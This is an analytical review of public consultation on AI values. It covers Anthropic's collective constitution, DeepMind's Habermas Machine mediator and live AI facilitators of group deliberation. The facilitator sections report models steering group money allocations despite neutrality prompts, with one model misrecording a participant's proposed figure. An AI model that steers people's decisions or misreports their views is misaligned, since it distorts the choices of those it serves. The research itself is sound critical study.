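The researchers estimated that the public's constitution and Anthropic's shared about half of their concepts. The public's constitution put more emphasis on objectivity, balance and accessibility for disabled people, and it described good behaviour more often than it prohibited bad behaviour.

Part of the overlap came from the organisers. Seven of the 21 seed statements were based on Anthropic's constitution, and five of those seven reappear in the public one, alone or merged with similar statements. Nine seeds reappear in total. One of the seven, on respect for human rights, was Anthropic's first example of a public principle that resembled its own. Its two examples of statements that divided the public, on individual liberty and the common good, were also seeds.

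Huang and colleagues think the seeds made little difference, because participants contributed so many other statements and mainly the first voters would have seen the seeds. Participants also voted down some seeds. Still, nine of the 75 principles came from seeds, and agreeing with a company's statement is weaker evidence of what you want than writing it yourself.

### The trained model

Anthropic trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions, so comparing them isolates the effect of the public's text. Most consultations don't allow such a good comparison.

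| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, rated by people | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, rated by people | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The last two rows are Elo scores, which convert head-to-head preferences into a rating. A gap of 22 points means raters would prefer Anthropic's version about 53 times in 100. Huang and colleagues call this gap only just statistically significant, while Anthropic reported no significant difference in its announcement. The direction of the gap is also uncertain, because Huang and colleagues discuss the score as harmlessness but label it "harmfulness" in their table.

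On a test of whether models fall back on stereotypes when a question doesn't give enough information to answer, the public's model showed less bias than the other model in all nine categories, including disability, though Anthropic described the difference as small. Its answers to political survey questions resembled those of Americans slightly less than the other model's did, by 2 to 3 percentage points across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues suspect this is because the public's insistence on impartiality made the model decline to give opinions more often.

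None of these tests measured whether the model followed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how far such models follow a specific principle. The examples give mixed evidence. Huang and colleagues count the model as agreeing with the public's rule against giving information without high confidence, but when asked whether it agreed, the model said that accuracy was a priority, then objected that withholding uncertain information could limit transparency.

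Anthropic also made training decisions that participants could not have voted on but that affected the models' behaviour. Early versions of both models answered "hey" with an apology for their previous harmful responses. The team fixed this by giving the harmlessness training data less weight, and found that the weighting mattered far more than it had expected. It later concluded that using the same training prompts for both models was probably a mistake, because some of the public's principles had little bearing on those prompts. The team doubted that it could have trained the models without close help from the inventors of Constitutional AI. An outside group could redo the selection of statements from the published data, but would struggle to find out how a different selection would have changed the model.

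### Legitimacy without a transfer of power

Some critics dismiss company-funded projects like this one as "democracy-washing", meaning that the company gains the appearance of public consent and gives up nothing. Anthropic's policy memo, *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), went further than the evidence in claiming that the method increased representation, accountability and transparency. There is a good case that it increased transparency, but the case for accountability is weak because participants had no way to hold Anthropic to the result. Huang and colleagues were more careful, writing that they did not take lightly the responsibility of "potentially invoking democratic legitimacy" and warning that their work could distract from the need for public input into how AI companies are run.

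One defence of the project is that a documented experiment is better than none. Developers were already choosing their models' values, usually without explaining how, and Anthropic disclosed its choices in enough detail for others to criticise them. Anyone can find the recycled seed statements because the organisers published the full list with the source of each. This is a good defence of the project as research, but it would be more convincing for a consultation if Anthropic had said beforehand what it would do with the answers, even if it had promised only to respond to each principle it did not adopt.

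Anthropic's follow-up was modest. Its *Model Card Claude 3*, published in March 2024, reports that the company added one principle from the project to Claude's constitution, encouraging respect for disability rights.

In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the list of principles with *Claude's Constitution*, a 79-page document that explains the company's reasoning to the model. Anthropic employees wrote it with contributions from several Claude models. Outside experts in fields such as law, psychology and philosophy also contributed, according to ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*. Anthropic held no public vote on the document. *Claude's Constitution* describes itself as the final authority on Anthropic's vision for Claude, but also says that some specialised models don't fully fit it. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz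 says he thinks it is too early to make the document hard to amend, but points out that Anthropic does not say who is in charge of amending it.

Anthropic has continued to ask for opinions. Its *Widening the conversation on frontier AI*, from May 2026, describes discussions with scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, which the company hopes "might inform" the constitution. One session led to an experiment in which Claude misbehaved less often in several internal tests when it could call up a reminder of its ethical commitments during a task. An AI interviewer also asked nearly 81,000 Claude users how they used AI and what they hoped and feared from it. Neither the invited experts nor the customers could vote on the rules.

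OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began instead by paying ten outside teams in 2023, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to develop their own ways of gathering public input. OpenAI remained free to ignore what they produced. In August 2025 it reported that it had asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave and compared their views with its Model Spec, the equivalent of Anthropic's constitution. It found broad agreement and changed the document in response to some of the disagreements. OpenAI applied public input to the rules for its actual products, which Anthropic did for only one principle, but like Anthropic it decided for itself which disagreements to act on.

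### Landemore's global consultation

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist who advised OpenAI's 2023 programme, thinks it never came close to what the company's reach made possible. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, an essay of August 2026, proposes a worldwide consultation in three tiers:

1. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI would ask their users what AI should do, what it should never do and who should govern it. Language models would turn the answers into a draft global constitution within months, showing where regions disagree.
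2. People would discuss the draft with one another online, with AI facilitators.
3. Local and national citizens' assemblies would feed into a global assembly, which could ratify, amend or replace the earlier text. The United Nations would be its natural convener.

The result would have moral weight but no court to enforce it, like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Landemore starts with the companies because she doubts there is time for anything slower, and because no government can reach a billion people in a week.

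Anthropic's 2023 project did not fully prove that the first tier can work, though she argues that it did. It had only 1,002 participants, and people, not language models, moderated and merged the statements. The later interviews did use AI on a large scale, but they collected opinions without trying to produce a text that people could accept or reject.

Landemore acknowledges that chatbot users may not represent humanity and that the models have values of their own. She suggests that several models should debate the draft, leaving a record of the positions they took and abandoned, though she concedes that a few companies would still control them all. In the first tier, those companies would collect and summarise answers to a question about who should govern them. Instead, the companies could supply the access and computing power while an independent body wrote the questions and system prompts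 and kept the original answers. Frazier suggests a People's AI Constitution Council in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (2026). The council might take on that job, though he leaves its exact form open. A government could also run the process. California already hosts Engaged California, an AI-assisted consultation on AI's effects on work and society. Gardels notes in *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late* that Anthropic's new head of global affairs helped design it.

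Landemore expects the slower tiers to take over before the first draft becomes fixed. But the first draft would set the agenda for everyone who came later, much as the seed statements did in 2023. And if time is as short as she fears, the assemblies would never meet, and the only global constitution would be the one the companies' models drafted.

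## The Habermas Machine: an AI that drafts the group's common statement

Landemore's plan needs language models that can turn conflicting answers into a text people will accept. Google DeepMind built such a system for small groups and named it the Habermas Machine, after Jürgen Habermas. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of the system in 2023 on UK residents, usually in groups of five. Members never talk to one another. Like a mediator who meets each side privately, the system proposes wording that all of them might accept.

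### From five opinions to one statement

The Habermas Machine uses two language models, both versions of DeepMind's Chinchilla that the researchers trained further for this task. A round takes about 15 minutes and covers one question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

1. Each participant has five minutes to write an opinion in private. The average length was 65 words.
2. The larger model reads all the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements for the group.
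3. The smaller model reads each participant's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the 16 candidates.
4. The software counts the predicted rankings as if they were ballots and keeps the winner. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has four winners.
5. Participants rate and rank these four statements, and the software counts their real rankings by the same rule.
6. Each participant writes a private critique of the winning statement.
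7. The models use the critiques, the original opinions and the winning statement to produce revised statements, which participants rate and rank in turn.
8. Participants choose between the winning first statement and the winning revised one.

The counting rule is the Schulze method, which compares statements two at a time. A statement that beats every other one wins. If the majorities form a loop, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the method compares how strong they are. The researchers wanted a rule that keeps near-identical statements from splitting the vote, since a model that writes 16 drafts will often repeat itself.

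People therefore vote several times, but only on drafts that have already won a simulated election. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that the system infers people's preferences in that election instead of asking for them.

### The experiments of 2023

The study involved 5,734 people, but that total appears to include the 2,473 whose answers trained the models. The abstract gives the full number for the comparison with human mediators, in which 439 people took part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes all 5,734 as a representative sample of UK residents, but the representative sample had only 200 people, and most of the others came from an online recruitment platform.

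To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to mediate. The mediators were trained and could earn a bonus of up to about half their basic pay by writing statements that the group preferred. The other members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine, and preferred the machine's 56 per cent of the time. The machine's statements were longer (126 words on average, against 105), but the researchers found that people endorsed them more strongly even after adjusting for length.

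That is a modest lead over amateurs, and professional mediators might have matched the machine. Another 155 people who had not taken part also rated the statements. They rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view, but no better at summarizing the opinions fairly or including the minority. The paper's one-page summary nevertheless lists "perceived fairness" among the qualities on which outside judges rated the machine higher.

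Another 1,692 people, in 349 groups, went through the full procedure. At the final vote, between 64 and 68 per cent of choices went to the revised statement. To test whether people favoured it simply because it came last and they had worked for it, the researchers had 245 new participants write critiques and then rank statements produced with and without them. Participants preferred the statements that used their critiques, so the critiques improved the text.

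Group members also moved closer to agreement. Tessler and colleagues measured this by subtracting the minority's percentage share of the group from the majority's, so a five-person group scores 20 if it splits 3 to 2 and 60 if it splits 4 to 1. The average score rose by about 8 points, equivalent to one person joining the majority in one of every five such groups. In 60 per cent of rounds, participants said afterwards that their own view had not changed, and in 30 per cent they said it had moved closer to the group's.

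A comparison group of 372 people read and rated one another's opinions instead of AI statements, and showed no convergence. They could not reply to each other, although the paper's summary says they "directly exchanged views". The result shows that a good joint statement produces more convergence than reading individual opinions, but not that the machine produces more than a conversation would. In an exploratory analysis, groups converged by a similar amount in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, so the procedure may matter more than who writes the statement.

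### How minorities fared

To measure how much weight minority opinions received, the researchers used software to convert each opinion and statement into numbers, then placed it on a line from disagreement to agreement. On average, 29 per cent of a group held the minority position. Minority opinions had a weight of 29 per cent in the first statements and 36 per cent in the revised ones. According to the researchers, the first draft suits the majority, and the second moves towards the minority after the minority objects.

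This is good evidence that the machine did not simply write down the majority's view, but weaker evidence that minorities got their reasons across. The measure records which side a text leans towards, and it accounts for only about 41 per cent of the variation in the positions people reported. A statement could lean towards the minority by the right amount and still leave out the minority's main argument. Opinions also moved towards the majority more often than away from it, with the majority growing in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds and the minority in 20 to 26 per cent.

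### The virtual citizens' assembly

The 200 representative participants met online for three one-hour sessions in April and May 2023. The Sortition Foundation, which organises citizens' assemblies, recruited them by lottery. They followed the same procedure as the earlier groups and heard none of the expert evidence that an assembly normally hears. All the groups considered the same nine questions, and opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five of them.

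| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The first two shifts are statistically strong and the other three are marginal. With nine questions, the chance of getting at least one marginal result by luck is more than one in three. Views on Brexit did not change at all. Opposition to free universal childcare rose from 33 to 41 per cent, but that could easily be chance.

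Groups that never met may all have moved the same way because careful thought led them to the same conclusion, or because they shared an AI mediator with a slight bias. The researchers tested for bias by checking whether groups whose statements leaned towards agreement, compared with their members' opinions, then moved further towards agreement. The relationship was positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.15). The paper's summary concludes that the shifts "were not attributable to biases in the AI", but this test can't establish that. Giving half the groups a different model or a human mediator would have been a stronger check.

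### Who decides what reaches the group

In these experiments, DeepMind convened the participants, developed the model and operated it. A public body that adopted the system could take over some of those roles, beginning with the choice of questions. DeepMind's researchers wrote 175 questions, had a language model generate 10,000 more in the same style, and kept about 5,500 after removing those likely to provoke offensive comments. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), objects that the designers and an AI thus set the whole agenda. One of the original questions asked whether to "further increase" corporate taxes, which could suggest to participants that these taxes had already gone up. But Palomo Hernández accepts that the system does not require its designers to set the agenda, because a group could bring its own questions.

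Control over the training data would be harder to hand over. The models learned what makes a good group statement, and who would like it, from 578 groups of UK residents discussing 1,630 questions. The small prediction model outperformed Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger DeepMind model that had no special training for the task. Current models may not need the extra training, but in 2024 accuracy depended heavily on having the right data, and whoever supplied it influenced whose preferences the machine could predict. In their 2026 paper on AI mediation, Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that people over 65 were underrepresented and that such models may misjudge people who write in non-standard English. DeepMind has published the data, so outsiders can at least examine it.

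An invented example shows what a wrong prediction can do. Five people compare statements P and Q.

| Participant | Actually prefers | Model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | P | P |
| Ben | P | P |
| Chloe | P | Q |
| Dev | Q | Q |
| Ella | Q | Q |
| **Winner** | **P, by 3 to 2** | **Q, by 3 to 2** |

The model has predicted Chloe's preference wrongly, so the software puts Q forward and discards P before anyone sees it. Errors like this are most likely to change the result of the simulated election when a group is closely divided, which is also when it most needs a mediator. If the model predicts each person's preference correctly 80 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it picks the true winner for 94 per cent of unanimous groups, 85 per cent of groups split 4 to 1, and only 65 per cent of groups split 3 to 2.

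The final human vote would not catch the mistake, because it offers only the winning first statement and the winning revised one. The earlier vote on four statements gives more protection, since something like P may win one of the other three simulated elections. Suppose each of the four elections comes down to Chloe's vote and the model predicts it wrongly 30 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all four elections go wrong, leaving the group with nothing like P, is less than one in a hundred. But the model uses the same paragraph by Chloe each time, so its errors may not be independent. If it makes the same error in all four elections, the chance stays at 30 per cent.

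Chloe can still explain in her critique what she dislikes about Q, and the revised statement may come to resemble P. But she doesn't know that P existed, so she has to work out by herself what is missing. Tessler and colleagues suggest letting participants see and correct the predicted rankings. Participants could then check the step where the error occurs, which would probably catch more errors than another vote on the surviving drafts.

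### Choosing the statement people will approve

DeepMind trained the system to write statements that people would endorse, but adding detail to a statement gives someone a reason to object. Tessler and colleagues found the statements informative in small groups but warned that aiming for endorsement in large groups might produce short, bland text.

*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence of this. It describes a public website where AI agents deliberate on behalf of absent users. One of the researchers, Michiel Bakker, also co-led the work on the Habermas Machine. The agents write candidate statements and rank them, and the Schulze method picks the winner. The team compared this method with nine other ways of producing a statement, using opinions from ten of the site's deliberations and two AI models as judges. The site's method came first for representing the agents'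 opinions. But on a five-point scale of how readily a policymaker could act on the statement, it scored only 2.2 and 1.5 from the two judges, while a single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9.

Low and colleagues conclude that a statement cannot be both fully representative and specific, but their two judges disagreed about this. One judge found the specific statements more representative than a plain summary in only 26 per cent of the clear-cut cases, and the other in 87 per cent. Both judges found the site's own statements bland, so that finding is better supported.

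Participants also don't choose the voting rule. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* that the Schulze method is a poor choice for finding common ground, because even a slight majority can override everyone else. They imagine a model that writes 99 neutral statements and one statement that insults a minority. If people regard the neutral statements as interchangeable and a slim majority prefers the insult, the insult wins. The method treats the 99 neutral statements as one, and DeepMind chose it for that property.

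They propose giving groups the power to block statements in proportion to their size. Thirty per cent of the participants could block a statement if they all preferred the same 70 per cent of the alternatives to it. In a group of five choosing among 16 drafts, two dissenters could block one by agreeing on ten drafts they liked better. Chooi and colleagues tested the idea on opinions and rankings that a language model had generated for 100 fictional people at a time. A rule based on vetoes almost always found a statement that no coalition could block, while the Schulze method's choices were further from that standard on average.

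Real groups might behave differently, and the veto depends on which drafts are available. An operator could weaken a minority's veto by having the model write few drafts that the minority likes. Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that participants would need to accept the source of the drafts.

None of this later work repeats DeepMind's experiments with new groups of people. The main results still come from the team that built the system and from models that are now several generations old. Newer models would probably write better statements and predict preferences more accurately, but someone would still have to decide which questions to ask and how to count the votes.

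### Approval without understanding

In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, objects that someone can approve of a statement without understanding the people who disagree with it. The experiments measured agreement and endorsement, but not whether participants came to respect or trust one another. Sætra thinks the friction of arguing with another person is the part of deliberation that reveals people's values, and the machine removes that friction. People who believe the machine is neutral may also examine its statements less carefully.

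DeepMind's researchers accept part of this, writing in 2024 that private mediation may lose the benefits of meeting in person, including the chance to build relationships. In return, people can say what they think without worrying about how others in the room will react. Their 2026 paper adds that participants often reported learning about other viewpoints and almost never reported feeling unwanted pressure. These self-reports are reassuring, but participants in other experiments have been satisfied with procedures that steered them.

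An AI can also prepare people to talk to each other instead of drafting their conclusion. Revel (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, ran an experiment with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Before the discussion, some participants talked to a chatbot that helped them examine their own views without pushing them towards a position. Their groups scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher on an index of discussion quality than groups that had not reflected beforehand, and their lead over groups that had reflected without AI was nearly as large. The gains were largest where members disagreed. Participants who used the chatbot also reported more empathy for people on the other side.

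The effect is small, and nobody has compared this approach directly with the Habermas Machine. Still, Revel measured the outcomes that Sætra found missing, and improved them while leaving the argument to the participants. An organiser who mainly wants citizens to understand one another has more reason to try this than to ask a model for a joint statement, though a committee that has to agree on a text by a deadline may reasonably prefer the statement.

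### Agreement that hides conflict

Palomo Hernández argues that the machine makes agreement compulsory, because it cannot end a session by reporting that people's positions are irreconcilable. A group might endorse "fair and sustainable" pensions while half its members want to raise the retirement age and half want to lower it.

The system's name adds to the dispute. DeepMind's researchers cite Habermas for the idea that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement. According to Palomo Hernández, Habermas expects participants to be open to agreement but does not require them to reach it, and has called consensus "unattainable". *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports a similar argument by another critic, Volpe, that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to speak for themselves.

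Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can set out a range of opinions, for example in the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y", and that people may endorse it as a fair account of where they differ. They also treat the machine's statements as proposals for further discussion, so Palomo Hernández goes too far in saying that the system treats the agreement as closed to further debate.

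The reply shows that the machine can report disagreement, but not that it will when it should. The simulated election favours an honest account of a conflict only if participants are likely to prefer it to a vaguer statement that everyone can accept. The software also returns a winner even if the group dislikes every option. The endorsement ratings would show this, so a convener should publish them with the statement. An operator could also require each set of four statements to include one that describes the main disagreement, and let the participants decide.

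*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* proposes a further check, in which the software would link each clause of a statement to the contributions that seem to have prompted it. It would then rewrite the statement without one of those contributions to see whether the clause changed. Participants could challenge clauses that misrepresented them, and those with less common views would get extra challenges. This could expose a compromise that nobody had asked for, but it would be less useful for finding a conflict that the statement left out.

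### The designer's theory of democracy

Palomo Hernández also objects that the system has a particular idea of democracy built into it. DeepMind's researchers judge deliberation by whether it is efficient, fair and able to include many people. Participants write privately twice and evaluate the machine's text twice, but never have to defend a view to anyone. Parties, unions and other organisations have no role. Farrell and Han make a similar complaint about AI deliberation in general. *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation* (Oleart and Palomo Hernández, 2025) extends the criticism to the habit of treating technology as the solution to democracy's problems.

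One part of the argument is out of date. Palomo Hernández calls the machine's standard of fairness utilitarian, meaning that it adds up everyone's expected satisfaction and picks the statement with the highest total. That describes a 2022 version. The 2024 system counts rankings, so how strongly each person feels doesn't affect the result.

Adding up satisfaction, counting rankings and giving minorities a veto reflect three theories of fairness, and each could lead to a different statement from the same drafts. Tessler and colleagues present the ability to change the selection rule as an advantage, because it makes the treatment of majorities and minorities explicit and adjustable. It is an advantage if participants or an accountable public body choose the rule before the process starts, but if the vendor chooses it, participants may not realise there was a choice.

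### The researchers' conditions for public use

The machine does not check facts or keep people on topic, so ill-informed opinions may produce an ill-informed statement. Tessler and colleagues therefore want any public use to be part of a larger process, with participants who represent the people affected and are willing to contribute in good faith. They mention expert testimony as one safeguard, provided it does not settle the result in advance. They also call for close attention to whether the process is fair, and in 2026 they added continuous monitoring and human intervention when something goes wrong to these recommendations.

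These conditions are sensible, but they leave most of the work to the convener. Recruitment may be difficult if people dislike the idea of an AI mediator. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* reports a separate study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation that used AI, though the study did not show them what such a system could produce. Participants may also fail to use the checks they have. On the Habermolt site, users could correct anything their agent had written for them, but only 8 of 91 ever revised an opinion. The site was designed to work without users present, so people in a live session might use the checks more.

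The hardest condition to guarantee is that participants act in good faith. The experiments had no political stakes, so participants had little reason to misstate their views. In a real dispute, people could gain by exaggerating their critiques, because the revised statements gave minorities more weight than their share of the group. Tessler and colleagues want researchers to try to manipulate the system before anyone relies on it, and warn that people who use it repeatedly may learn to manipulate it even without understanding how it works.

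## Live AI facilitators: Google DeepMind's charity experiment

The Habermas Machine keeps the members of a group apart and works from what each of them writes. A live AI facilitator joins a group's conversation, where it can ask questions, sum up or call on someone while people are still making up their minds. In November 2025, another team at Google DeepMind tested such facilitators in experiments reported in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*. The 879 participants, a few of whom took part twice, worked in groups of three to divide $7,200 of real money among nine charities.

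Each group held three five-minute text discussions. Before each one, participants read about three of the charities and privately split a budget among the charities. After the discussion, they split it again. The researchers told participants that groups whose members agreed more closely would have more influence on the final payout.

The first experiment, with 204 people, compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini. All three had the same one-sentence prompt, which asked them to help the group explore its options and move towards an exact split. The second, with 675 people, used only Gemini. Each group had one round without a facilitator and one with each of two more careful prompts. The summarising prompt told the model to recap people's views and point out overlaps and tensions. The principles prompt listed six ways in which discussions go wrong, such as one person staying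 quiet or everyone agreeing too fast, with a remedy for each.

| Second experiment, average per round | No facilitator | Summarising | Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus before discussion (maximum 100) | 88.7 | 87.6 | 87.9 |
| Consensus after discussion | 95.9 | 96.1 | 95.0 |
| "I felt heard and understood" (1 to 5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Words written by the three participants | 134 | 128 | 132 |
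| Words written by the facilitator | 0 | 186 | 120 |
| Inequality (variance in members' turns) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |

### One charity lost money

Neither prompt raised consensus significantly. There was little room for improvement, because the median group without a facilitator already finished with a perfect score.

Facilitation changed what some groups decided. The Global Fund for Women's average share of a round's budget was 5.5 percentage points lower under the principles prompt than without a facilitator, and 3.8 points lower under the summarising prompt. Together, the two shifts cost the charity only about $65 of the $6,281 that the second experiment paid out, by a rough calculation that ignores the weighting for consensus. In a $10 million city budget, a 5.5-point shift would be $550,000.

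Both prompts told the model to be neutral. The summarising prompt also told it not to suggest allocations or add arguments, and the principles prompt told it not to lead or persuade. Unlike the moderators in the Yale experiment, who moved votes by stating opinions, these facilitators had no opinion to state. An auditor who read only the prompts would have found nothing wrong.

### How a summary becomes an anchor

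Parisi and colleagues think that the facilitators influenced allocations by repeating what participants had proposed. When a facilitator restates an unusual split that someone suggested, the figure becomes an anchor that pulls later judgements towards it. It may also look more official than it did when a stranger typed it. This explanation fits the finding that allocations moved most for the charities on which people without a facilitator disagreed most.

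A conversation from the first experiment shows how this could happen. The group was dividing money among two animal charities and one that houses orphans. One member had split the money 40/40/20, and another, who had given nothing to the orphans, offered to change. The facilitator, Gemini, mentioned the 50/50/0 split in each of its next five messages, and everyone had accepted it within three minutes of the start. Gemini had asked whether anyone wanted to argue for a symbolic sum for the orphans. All three members preferred animals from the beginning and were pleased with the result, so they might have chosen that split anyway.

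GPT-5 mini intervened more heavily in another group. It began by proposing three splits of its own, including one labelled "urgent need", which a participant soon chose. Near the end, another participant asked for a 40/40/20 split and explained that the 20 was for the rainforest charity, but the facilitator recorded it as 40. As a result, its last proposal gave that charity 21 per cent instead of the 14 per cent its averaging method should have given, and the chat closed four seconds later.

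But anchoring does not fully explain the main result. If a facilitator repeats high outliers as readily as low ones, their effects should roughly cancel out over many groups, but the Global Fund for Women lost money under both prompts. Parisi and colleagues also noticed this repetition mainly in summarising facilitators, yet the principles prompt produced the larger drop. Under that prompt, the model most often flagged agreement that was too quick or lacked reasons, and usually checked whether everyone really agreed. That may have hurt a charity whose case was harder to put in a sentence. Researchers could test the anchoring explanation by forbidding a facilitator to repeat any figures.

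### How firm the steering result is

The researchers designed the experiment to measure consensus and describe their analysis of individual charities as exploratory. Nine charities and two prompts give 18 comparisons, so one could easily look significant by chance. The result for the Global Fund for Women (p < 0.001) remains significant after correcting for this. But the researchers' test treats observations as independent, and members of the same group usually finished with very similar splits. If the researchers applied the test to individuals' splits, they overstated their certainty.

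They also report that Gemini increased donations to an animal charity in the first experiment. That claim is weaker because the first experiment had no rounds without a facilitator, so the comparison has to use participants from the second experiment.

The setting may have made anchoring more likely. People with five minutes to agree and a reward for doing so have good reason to accept any exact figure on the screen. In a longer discussion with a serious conflict of interest, they might resist it, or the facilitator might have more chances to influence them. Without a human facilitator for comparison, nobody can tell whether a person with the same instructions would have shifted the money as much.

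### Feeling included and being included

When asked which round they preferred and why, many participants chose one with a facilitator and wrote that it had made sure everyone was heard. Yet members' shares of the conversation did not become more equal. Under the principles prompt, the model made 251 invitations for a quiet member to speak, but these had little effect on the inequality in turns.

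Under the summarising prompt, the model wrote more than the three participants combined. In the first experiment, Gemini and GPT-5 mini wrote about five times as much as the people did, and participants liked them better than Haiku, which wrote less.

Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion". The phrase fits participants' written explanations better than their ratings, since they rated feeling heard slightly lower with a facilitator than without one. Parisi and colleagues also report greater trust in rounds where the facilitator influenced the result, but none of their survey questions were about trust, so the finding is better described as a preference for those rounds.

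Counting turns may also miss a form of inclusion, as when someone speaks only once but the facilitator puts their point to the whole group.

What participants feel and what researchers measure can also differ in the opposite direction. Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, tested ArgumentBot, which follows a chat and raises arguments that nobody has mentioned. They compiled its list of arguments from a survey of 66 experts on AI in healthcare. Groups of four or five people discussed the subject for ten minutes. In some groups, the bot intervened three times, each time with an argument picked at random from those still missing.

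In the first trial, with 1,786 people, participants in groups with the bot made 16.2 distinct arguments on average, compared with 14.7 in groups without it. In the second, with 2,611 people, the average rose from 15.4 to 17.4 when the bot appeared as a moderator, and to 16.6 when its label also disclosed that it was an AI. These increases may simply reflect participants taking up about half of what the bot supplied, but that was its purpose. The balance of participation did not change. But an organiser who looked only at the ratings from the second trial would have switched the bot off, because people generally rated discussions with it as less representative and felt that members had a less balanced chance to contribute.

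The ArgumentBot trials could not have shown whether the bot steered opinions. Vuk and colleagues asked people for their views on AI in healthcare beforehand, but their hypotheses were about the discussion rather than people's final opinions. Choosing missing arguments at random is a sensible safeguard, although whoever writes the list of arguments still decides what counts as missing.

### Influence with a standard to judge it by

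*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* reports an experiment in which 138 groups of three had to choose the best of three job candidates. The task had a right answer, so helpful influence could be told from harmful. Each member held some information that the others lacked, and a group could be sure of the answer only by pooling it. All three members picked the right candidate in 33 per cent of the groups without AI and 57 per cent of those with it. The AI, which did not know the answer, summarised, prompted quiet members and argued for alternatives when a group seemed to be settling too soon.

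A facilitator that pushed groups towards the wrong candidate would have lowered that score, so this design can detect harmful steering. But a group counted as correct only if it was unanimous, and facilitation made unanimity much more likely. So some of the gain may have come from persuading the last dissenter rather than from better reasoning.

*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,475 people in 281 groups did a task similar to the one in DeepMind's experiment. Unlike DeepMind's, it tested human facilitators as well as AI. The AI got people to share more information, but neither it nor the human facilitators significantly changed the groups' final decisions.

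Most public questions have no established right answer, so *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls as its benchmark. These polls survey a representative sample of people before and after they read balanced briefings, talk in small groups and question experts. The researchers had 4,088 Americans each chat with one of six AI models. Most participants discussed policies from a set of 65 proposals, and the rest discussed travel. The researchers then checked whether opinions moved in the same directions as in four earlier deliberative polls.

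The changes correlated positively with those in the polls, but only among people who had discussed the policies. This is good evidence that the models' influence was not arbitrary. Unlike the polls, however, the chats did not reduce the spread of opinions or bring Democrats and Republicans closer together.

DeliberationBench could detect a model that generally pushed people away from the views they would reach through deliberation. It would be poor at detecting the kind of steering that DeepMind's team found, because a correlation across 65 proposals can hide a strong push on one. About half of the proposals concerned how chatbots should behave, a subject in which the models' developers have an interest. Each person talked to a model alone, so the experiment cannot show what happens when a facilitator repeats one member's proposal to the rest of a group.

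Hewitt and colleagues also have to assume that the polls were fair. Three of the four, including a 2021 poll on climate and energy, used the same automated moderator.

### Stanford's moderator and the Finnish test

That moderator was Stanford University's Online Deliberation Platform, which more than 30,000 people used between 2018 and 2025. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes a system that does much less than a chatbot. People talk by video in groups of about ten. The software queues speakers, gives each 45 seconds and shows organiser-vetted arguments for and against each proposal. It also prompts anyone who has been silent for about three minutes. It does not summarise the discussion or take a position, so it cannot anchor the discussion on one person's proposal in the same way.

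The AI facilitator can still influence what people talk about. Some of its prompts mention the argument on the organisers' list that the group has discussed least. If the list has six arguments for a proposal and three against, participants will probably get more reminders of the case in favour. Administrators can also watch a room unseen, send a prompt to a chosen person, and overrule the group's vote on whether to move to the next topic. However, the platform logs administrators' interventions and skips some prompts at random, which lets researchers estimate the prompts' effects.

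In *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2025) compared the 962 people in the climate poll with 661 who only filled in the questionnaires. Participants' opinions changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions, almost always towards more action on climate change. On many issues, Republican support rose from around 35 per cent to 55 per cent or more. A year later, people who cared more about climate change were more likely to want Democrats to control Congress, but only if they had taken part in the poll.

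These effects are large, but the study cannot show whether the moderator caused them. The control group had no briefings, experts or discussion, so any of these could have caused the change. Participants rated the platform at least as highly as people in other projects had rated human moderators, but those ratings don't show what caused the change.

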